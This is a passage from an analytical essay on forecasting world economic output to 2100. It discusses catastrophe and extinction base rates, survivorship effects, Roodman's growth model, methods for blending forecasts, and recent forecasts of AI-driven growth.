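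Large volcanic eruptions are the closest thing to an exception. By one recent estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years on average, which would mean our species has survived about a dozen. The largest of the past two million years came 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

The next table converts these rates into chances per century. The ranges cover different kinds of uncertainty, but all assume that the underlying rate stays constant.

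| Outcome | Exposed unit | Chance per century | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person falls by 15% or more | One country | 82% | 73–89%, if cases are independent |
| The state ends | One ancient empire | 37% | 28–45%, from the number of cases |
| Epidemic as intense as 1918 | World | 22% | 18–26%, from errors in the records |
| War with the battle deaths of the Second World War | World | 37–43% | 23–55%, for one standard error in α |
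| Extinction from natural causes | Humanity | Below 0.11% | Below 0.7% with near certainty |

### Survivorship

A survival record has a flaw that a record of wars does not, because nobody is left to record an extinction. If 1,000 planets each had an early human species, and the risk were so high that 999 of the species died out within 200,000 years, the people on the remaining planet would see 200,000 years of survival and might conclude that their world was safe. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect, and philosophers discuss it as the anthropic principle.

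The issue also comes up in Roodman's work, where a growth equation fitted to data from 1 million BCE gave a 97.8% chance that an economy starting at that date would decay instead of taking off. He simulated 99 histories, and only one escaped decay. The table gives the probability of decay for each of his four fits, with standard errors in brackets, in percentage points. The fourth column shows the level of output below which depreciation outweighs reinvestment.

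| Start of data | Data after 1950 | Output at the start | Output tends to shrink below | Chance of never taking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | $50 million | $77 million | 97.8% (7) |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | $50 million | $45 million | 61% (51) |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | $1.6 billion | $1.2 billion | 15% (55) |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | $1.6 billion | $69 million | 1.6 × 10^−10 |

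Roodman offers two explanations for the 97.8%. The model may be roughly right, in which case humanity was very lucky, and only a lucky species could study the question. Or the model may be seriously incomplete, since it has no Malthusian balance between population and income and uses the same constants before and after the evolution of language.

The second explanation is much better. Dropping most of the annual data after 1950 can't affect the odds that people survived the Stone Age, yet it moves the estimate from 97.8% to 61%. In the first row, the economy also starts below the threshold under which it tends to shrink, so it is expected to decline. Without a Malthusian force to push population back up, only good luck could prevent that decline.

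Survivorship could still distort the extinction ceilings, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how badly. They assumed that a species must pass some further step, such as language or science, before it can study its own past. In their simplest version, that step has the same small chance of happening each year. Counting only the species that reach it changes the likelihood of a rate μ. In the worst case, where the step is extremely improbable, the likelihood becomes:

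(1 + μt) × e^(−μt)

Setting this to 0.1 gives μt = 3.89 instead of 2.30. For a 200,000-year record, the ceiling rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, and survivorship can't raise it further in this version.

The limit exists because a high risk of extinction leaves a species little time to develop science. If species typically died out after 1,000 years, the few that developed science would have done so unusually fast, and would find that they had existed for about 1,000 years. Humans have survived 200 times as long. Long survival is therefore evidence of low risk, even though a species must survive to estimate that risk.

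The argument fails if every species needs exactly 200,000 years to develop science, because any species able to study its own record would then find one at least that long, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this assumption as overconfident. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, a species would survive 200,000 years about once in 485 million attempts (e^(−20); they give 1 in 200 million). Anyone defending the assumption has to believe that developing science unusually early is even less likely than that.

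They add that some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, but this behaviour became widespread in Europe only about 45,000 years ago. The timing of such steps therefore varies. But people in several distant regions took up farming within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that climate set the earliest possible date. A partly fixed schedule would weaken the ceilings somewhat, but only a very rigid one could remove them.

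### Dangers with no long record

The ceilings apply only to risks that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Our ancestors' survival is not evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or artificial intelligence, because they never faced them. It is still some evidence about natural dangers that modern life makes worse. If natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have raised that risk at least 14-fold.

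The zero-event method gives a different result for nuclear war. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. With the same one-in-ten cut-off, this 81-year record rules out only rates above 2.303/81, or 2.8% a year. At 2.8% a year, the chance of a nuclear war within a century would be 94%.

Forecasters therefore have to break the problem into steps and supply their own numbers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues start with President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest ceiling for natural causes. But 1962 was probably the worst year of the nuclear age. Spread over 81 years, that risk averages about 1 in 240,000 a year, below the 1 in 87,000 ceiling. The example supports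 their conclusion that human-made risks probably exceed natural ones only if other years or other weapons added much more risk.

Another method extrapolates from smaller events. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, took a power law with an α of 0.5 from studies of chemical and biological terrorism. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then (5 billion)^(−0.5), or 0.000014. They assumed one attack a year and a one-in-ten chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million per year. They call the method naive, and the result is very sensitive to α. Using 0.4 instead of 0.5 multiplies it by about nine. The method also assumes that whatever limits small attacks, such as the attackers' skill, applies equally to an attack on the whole species.

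In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord openly relied on judgment to estimate the chance of existential catastrophe, which includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. He put the chance over the following century at 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI that people fail to control. His natural figure agrees well with the fossil record, but there is no comparable record for checking the others. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power law implies about 1 in 7,000 per century for biological attacks, some 240 times lower than Ord's figure for engineered pandemics, although the two do not cover quite the same events.

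Groups of forecasters also disagree. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. Superforecasters are people with excellent records on short-range questions, but neither group has a track record on questions like this one.

Part of the disagreement is about how hard it would be to kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all people across a very wide range of environments, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The step from billions of deaths to extinction has the least evidence, and every estimate includes a guess about it.

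### Growth that uses up its resources

Roodman approached collapse from the side of growth itself. He took his simulated economy with several inputs, in which output explodes around 1800, and allowed natural resources to change. Let R be the stock of resources and Y be output:

change in R per year = 0.001·R − 0.01·Y

Nature renews the stock by 0.1% a year, and each unit of output uses up 0.01 units of it, so the stock grows as long as output is less than a tenth of the stock. The stock starts out plentiful, so it rises slowly for millennia, and the extra resources bring the takeoff forward by about 1,000 years. Then output rises sharply, the stock plunges, and output falls to zero.

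The crash is abrupt because resources have an exponent of only 0.1 in the formula for output. A 90% loss of resources lowers output by 21%, since 0.1^0.1 is 0.79. The economy therefore keeps consuming resources at nearly its full rate until almost nothing is left. In a real economy, prices would rise as the stock shrank, and people would use less or look for substitutes. Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic.

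Roodman thinks output could plunge as well as soar, but his estimates from history do not support a plunge. On his preferred fit, an economy of today's size has almost no chance of decaying. The simulated crash appears only after he adds the resource equation, and he chose its constants for illustration instead of estimating them from history. Steady growth of 2% a year would also eventually exhaust the resource stock if each unit of output kept using up the same amount.

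How societies responded to past shocks is a better test of instability. In an unstable system, a loss should lead to further losses, as in Roodman's equation, where a smaller economy grows more slowly. Societies have instead tended to recover, at least over decades. World output grew by only 0.6% a year in the 1940s, which included most of the Second World War, and then by 4.6% a year in the 1950s. Wages in much of Europe rose after the Black Death, and population eventually recovered.

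Faster growth could still make collapse more likely, because people would develop dangerous technologies sooner and put more strain on the climate and other natural systems. An upward-bending GWP curve is not evidence for this argument, which depends on particular weapons and resources that a forecaster has to assess case by case.

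## Combining the historical base rate with an inside-view forecast

World output in 2100 could be a few times today's level, thousands of times that level, or below it. The conventional forecast, the long growth record and the history of catastrophes are each relevant to a different part of that range, so a forecast for 2100 needs a probability for each part. Roodman compares the views informally. Although most of the probabilities are guesses, writing them down lets other people change one and see how much the forecast depends on it.

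### A procedure for blending forecasts

1. Express each forecast as a probability distribution for the same quantity at the same date.
2. Give each forecast a starting weight.
3. Multiply each weight by the probability that the forecast gave to what has since happened, then rescale the weights to add up to 100%.
4. Set aside some probability for outcomes that none of the forecasts covers, including catastrophes.
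5. Report several percentiles of the combined distribution, and show how they change under other weights.

A conventional forecast is usually a growth rate and Roodman's is an explosion year, so they can't be averaged directly. We can compare them by finding when GWP reaches the same level under each. On the line that Roodman drew through the historical record, GWP reaches $500 trillion in 2037. At 2.5% growth from about $90 trillion in 2026, it reaches that level around 2095.

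Forecasting income levels also makes it harder to name a growth rate carelessly. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

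The adjustment for past performance depends heavily on which years the forecaster scores. Roodman's test on the whole record since 10,000 BCE favours acceleration over constant growth by about 25 trillion to one. That result should not count against the conventional forecast, because nobody who expects 2.5% growth this century thinks the world grew at 2.5% in 5000 BCE. Both views do apply to recent decades, and for 1980 to 2019, a forecast that each decade would repeat the last did about six times as well as Roodman's model.

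Finally, the forecaster should combine the forecasts' probability distributions rather than average their growth rates. If one forecast is centered on 2.5% and another on 10%, the average is a rate that is unlikely under either forecast. A combined distribution keeps both possibilities, with a large peak near 2.5% and a small one near 10%.

### A worked example for 2100

Suppose a forecaster starts with odds of three to one in favour of the conventional forecast over an accelerating curve. Multiplying by the factor of six raises the odds to 18 to one. The forecaster then assigns a 3% probability to stagnation and 2% to catastrophe. Splitting the remaining 95% at 18 to one gives the conventional forecast 90% and acceleration 5%.

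For each scenario, the table gives the centre and standard deviation of a bell curve for average annual growth in GWP from 2026 to 2100.

| Scenario | Weight | Average growth | GWP in 2100 at the central rate (trillion 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 90% | 2.5% ± 0.5 | 560 |
| Acceleration | 5% | 10% ± 2.5 | 104,000 |
| Stagnation | 3% | 0.5% ± 0.5 | 130 |
| Catastrophe | 2% | −2% ± 1 | 20 |

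The numbers are illustrative. The acceleration scenario uses a large finite figure in place of the infinity in Roodman's projection. Growth could average 10% a year if the world economy grew at 3% for another 53 years and then at 30% for 21. Catastrophe here means a loss of output that lasts until 2100. A disaster that halved output in 2040 would not count if growth over the next 60 years were 1.2 percentage points faster than it otherwise would have been, because output would have caught up by 2100.

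Output in 2100 equals $90 trillion × (1 + average growth rate)^74. Output rises with the growth rate, so each percentile of the growth rate converts to the same percentile of output.

| Percentile | Conventional forecast alone (trillion 1990 dollars) | All four scenarios (trillion 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 240 | 20 |
| 5th | 310 | 210 |
| 50th (median) | 560 | 560 |
| 90th | 890 | 990 |
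| 95th | 1,010 | 1,800 |
| 99th | 1,290 | 420,000 |

Adding the other scenarios multiplies the 99th percentile by more than 300. The median doesn't change, because the 5% probability above the conventional range balances the 5% below it. Even if the whole 10% went to acceleration, the median would rise only to $590 trillion.

The median therefore barely reflects how much a forecaster has learned from the long record. Two forecasters can give nearly the same median even if one thinks a transformed economy is a real possibility and the other has never considered it.

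### How the result changes with the assumptions

Each row below changes one assumption. When this raises or lowers a scenario's weight, the conventional forecast's weight changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Change | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 560 | 1,800 | 420,000 |
| Acceleration gets 1% | 210 | 550 | 1,000 | 2,100 |
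| Acceleration gets 24% | 210 | 630 | 400,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Accelerating growth averages 5% ± 1 | 210 | 560 | 1,400 | 6,000 |
| Catastrophe gets 10% | 20 | 540 | 1,800 | 420,000 |
| Conventional growth centres on 1.6% | 130 | 290 | 1,000 | 420,000 |
| Conventional growth has twice the spread | 120 | 560 | 4,400 | 420,000 |

(GWP in 2100, in trillions of 1990 dollars.)

The median changes much only when the conventional forecast changes. Assuming growth of 1.6%, roughly what the OECD's central path implies, cuts the median by almost half. For anyone who needs a single central figure, the choice between 1.6% and 2.5% therefore matters more than the dispute over the long record.

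The upper tail depends on how much weight acceleration gets and how it is defined. In the original example, the 95th percentile falls at the border between the conventional and accelerating scenarios, so a small change in the weight can move it enormously. A report that gave only the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles could hide the tail entirely or make it dominate because of a difference of one or two percentage points in the weight, and nobody can justify the weight that precisely.

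The row with 24% reflects a disagreement about how to score forecasts against the past. The factor of six penalises a curve on which growth should already have reached 7%. It does not apply to a forecaster who expects steady growth until machines can replace most workers and explosive growth after that. This forecaster and the conventional one predicted much the same growth for the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s, so data from those decades do not favour either of them. Without the penalty, the starting odds stay at three to one and acceleration keeps about 24%. Forecasters who make their prediction conditional in this way avoid the evidence against the curve, but they also can't use its good fit as support, so they need another justification for their starting weight.

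### Why the mean is a poor summary

The mean of the combined distribution in the original example is about $20,500 trillion, nearly 37 times the median. The acceleration scenario has a 5% probability but accounts for about 97% of the mean. Under this distribution, there is a 96% chance that output in 2100 will be lower than the mean.

Using Roodman's model unmodified makes the mean of the combined forecast useless. In that model, explosion is almost inevitable by the end of the century, and output after an explosion is infinite. Expected output is therefore infinite if the model gets any weight above zero, whether one in a billion or 50%. The model also gives a positive chance of explosion within any period, however short, so even next year's expected output is infinite.

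A forecaster could impose a ceiling on output, but then the ceiling determines the answer. With a 1% weight on the model and a ceiling of a million times today's output, the explosion contributes $900,000 trillion to the mean. Raising the ceiling tenfold raises that contribution tenfold, with no change in the evidence. Averaging the logarithm of output, a common way to reduce the influence of large numbers, also fails, because the logarithm of infinity is infinite and the logarithm of zero output, after an extinction, is minus infinity.

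Suppose one policy halves the risk of catastrophe and another leaves it unchanged. If there is some chance of infinite output under both, expected output is infinite under both and can't be used to rank them. Decision-makers do better to use the probabilities of particular outcomes, such as growth above 30% or output in 2100 below today's, and judge separately how good or bad each would be.

### Current forecasts of growth from AI

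The example treats the conventional forecast as given, but economists have been revising theirs because of artificial intelligence. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. In twelve of them, AI adds less than three percentage points to annual growth, and in several it adds less than half a point. The other two forecasts are 18% and 30%. Cunningham lists all 14 as extra growth, but his summaries show that these two are total growth rates, so the gap between them and the rest is slightly smaller than it looks.

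The lowest forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper on the economics of AI. He assumed that AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the American economy and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He estimated that automating a task would cut its labour costs by 27%. Since labour is only part of total cost, productivity would rise by no more than 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year.

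MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula. Their median estimate was 0.68 points a year, almost ten times as much. They also tried an outside view, with earlier technologies as the reference class. If AI resembles the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, it adds 1.3 points a year, and if it resembles the American digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, it adds 0.8. These technologies are far more recent than the farming revolution, but using them as the reference class assumes that AI is a similarly ordinary technology, which is the point in dispute.

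The 30% figure comes from GATE, a model that Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI built. With its default settings, world growth reaches that rate by 2035. The model sets investment at the level an ideal planner would choose, which for AI in 2025 was about $25 trillion, far above actual spending. Erdil has said he does not expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh got the 18% figure by assuming that machines take over all work within 20 years.

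These results all come from models, and most give little indication of how likely the models' assumptions are. Survey respondents are asked to weigh the assumptions as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed five groups about the American economy up to 2050. The respondents included 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

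The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The survey median is therefore 0.8 points above the long-run forecast. If world growth exceeded its long-run baseline by the same amount, the OECD's 1.6% would become 2.4%. AI would then roughly cancel the decline in conventional forecasts since 2020, and the 2.5% in the worked example would again be a reasonable central estimate. This is a rough shortcut, however, because it applies an American survey to the whole world.

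Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts that assumed rapid AI progress, with systems surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5%, and the experts as a whole expected about 4%. These rates are high for the United States, but it grew about that fast after the Second World War. The range of answers was much wider than in the unconditional forecasts, which suggests that the economists were far less sure of these forecasts.

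Growth of 3.5% in that scenario is far below GATE's results. Even when the two sides agree about what machines will be able to do, their growth forecasts can differ by a factor of eight. Karger and colleagues divided the variation in experts' long-run forecasts between beliefs about the pace of AI progress and beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and found that most of it came from the economic effects. Cunningham had argued that the pace of progress was the main source of disagreement.

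Moll and Imas expect an explosion in AI capabilities and think it has already begun, yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They see 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they call the uncertainty enormous and say they are not making a forecast. They argue that double-digit growth requires several things at once, including fast automation across the whole economy, continued spending on whatever gets automated, and automated research that speeds up technology. If there were five independent conditions, each with a 70% chance, the chance of all five would be 17%. The conditions are probably related, which would raise that figure. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

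Moll has bet that real output per person in the United States will not grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* reports that he would pay $80,000 if he loses and receive $20,000 if he wins. Those stakes are fair if such growth has a 20% chance of happening. The philosopher Will MacAskill and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took the other side, so they presumably think the chance is higher. Robin Hanson, whose work on growth phases suggests the economy will grow far faster at some uncertain date, sided with Moll.

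Scenario studies describe possible futures without trying to estimate their probabilities. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, describes three possible paths to 2030. AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth in the modest path, and growth reaches 15% a year in the extreme one. A forecaster can combine these paths in a mixture but has to choose the weight for each.

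Fewer forecasts cover the whole century. In his 2021 report, Davidson judged explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu later put the chance at about 50% if people develop AI that can broadly replace human labour. The overall forecast therefore depends heavily on how likely such AI is. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that people will develop it, and expects no explosive growth without it, would put the overall chance of explosive growth at 30%.

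| Forecast | Place and period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States, ten years | 0.07 points extra a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Ten years | 0.7 to 1.3 points extra a year |
| OECD central path | World, later this century | About 1.3% a year |
| Karger and colleagues, median of each group | United States | 2.5% a year |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid AI progress | United States, by 2050 | 3.5% a year |
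| Moll and Imas, baseline | Advanced economies, next 10 to 15 years | 4% to 5% a year |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | By 2030 | 15% a year |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Within 20 years | 18% a year |
| GATE, default settings | World, by 2035 | 30% a year |

The long record is a weak check on forecasts over such short periods. Output growth accelerated twice in 15.5 doublings of output. If output grows at 2.5% a year, that frequency implies about a 4% chance that another acceleration begins by the end of 2035 and about a 10% chance by the end of 2050. Measuring the frequency per calendar year instead gives chances of 0.15% and 0.4%. Either way, a central forecast of 2.5% to 5% is compatible with the record if the forecaster also assigns some probability to much faster growth, but we can't tell from a median whether the surveyed economists did so.

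The same historical record provides almost no support for 30% growth by 2035. Even Roodman's model, which starts from growth about twice as fast as the world's actual rate, typically doesn't reach 30% until 2043. Anyone who expects it by 2035 needs arguments specific to AI.

### The forecasters' own records

One way to choose between these forecasters is to compare their past accuracy, and recent AI progress provides an unusually clear test. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

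Some of the misses were large. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. The best score was 94% by September.

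Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the older one. He attributes many of his misses to this choice. The approach is close to what Kahneman and Tversky recommend when predictability is low, but here it made the forecasts worse. This is a single case, and the misses are not independent, because the benchmarks and revenues all reflect the same surge in AI progress. Results over 18 months are also weak evidence of how well the same people would forecast over 75 years.

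More importantly, AI progress and GWP growth are different quantities. Most forecasters were badly wrong about AI progress, but they also predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, reports that they were right. We would expect this if weak links or slow adoption limit AI's effect on the economy, but also if large effects are about to arrive.

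The scores therefore justify correcting only the forecast of AI progress. The average economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and Todd's results suggest that this was too low. But even if the economists were certain of rapid progress, their growth forecast would rise only from 2.5% to 3.5%. In the worked example, centring the conventional forecast on 3.5% roughly doubles median output in 2100, to about $1,150 trillion. For growth to be explosive, the economists would also have to be wrong about the effect of capable AI on output, and nobody has a forecasting record on that question yet.

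### Whether steady frontier growth is the better base rate

Many economists would reply that the past two centuries are a far better guide than the past 12,000 years. The data are much better than any ancient estimate, and they describe an economy with markets, firms and organised research, like today's. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, a period that saw the arrival of railways, electricity and computers. On this view, the right reference class for AI is the other great inventions of the industrial era, none of which changed the growth rate for long.

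This reply is convincing for the next decade or two, and it is a good reason to keep most of the weight on conventional growth. It is weaker as an argument about the tail. Frontier growth did not shift to a much faster rate during the two centuries, so we cannot use them to measure directly how often such shifts happen. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate. If frontier growth had a chance to change fundamentally in each of the 206 years since 1820 and never did, the chance of a change in the next 74 years is 74/281, or 26%, under this rule. With the more sceptical starting point that Davidson used for AGI, a 1 in 300 chance in the first year, it is 13%. Both figures include slowdowns as well as accelerations.

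The steady trend is also in income per person, whereas the forecast here is of total output. Because American population growth has slowed, the same 1.7% growth per person gives total growth of about 4.6% a year in the 1820s but only 2.4% in the 2010s. The frontier record therefore does not show that total output grows at a constant rate, and a forecaster also has to forecast population. A trend can be reliable before anyone can explain it, but Roodman's point that theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth is a reason to be cautious about extending this one to 2100.

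The modern record gives the better estimate of future growth if nothing fundamental changes, but only the longer historical record includes cases of fundamental change.

### How far history lowers the burden of proof

Over the long record, world growth has risen from well under 0.1% a year to around 3%, and this is true whether it rose smoothly, in phases or in a single step. That rise is a good argument against starting with a probability of explosive growth this century as low as 1 in 10,000, as someone might if they regard steady growth as close to a law of nature.

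The starting probability of explosive growth determines how strong the other evidence must be to make it likely. Suppose new evidence about AI is ten times as likely to appear in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that is not. Multiplying the odds by ten raises a starting probability of 5% to 34%, but raises 1 in 10,000 only to about 1 in 1,000. If the evidence is a hundred times as likely, the results are 84% and 1%. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still make very different forecasts because one of them started with a much lower probability.

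The long record lowers the burden of proof for explosive growth but does not remove it. At a probability of 5%, the odds against explosive growth are 19 to one, and the record is not enough to overcome them. Past accelerations are also too few and too irregular to predict the date of another. Nor does the record show that AI would cause it. Roodman names AI as the most plausible channel for another explosion, but that is his judgment about technology. Output is the only variable in his equation, so the explosion year it gives does not depend on AI.

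Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. The usual argument for AI-driven growth relies on a feedback loop between output and ideas, and people believe in that loop partly because it fits the long record. A forecaster who gives acceleration more weight because of the 12,000-year record, and then raises the weight again because in theory AI would restore the loop, has used the record in both steps. Evidence that machines are replacing workers across the economy, or that automated research is raising productivity outside software, would be independent of the record and would deserve full weight.
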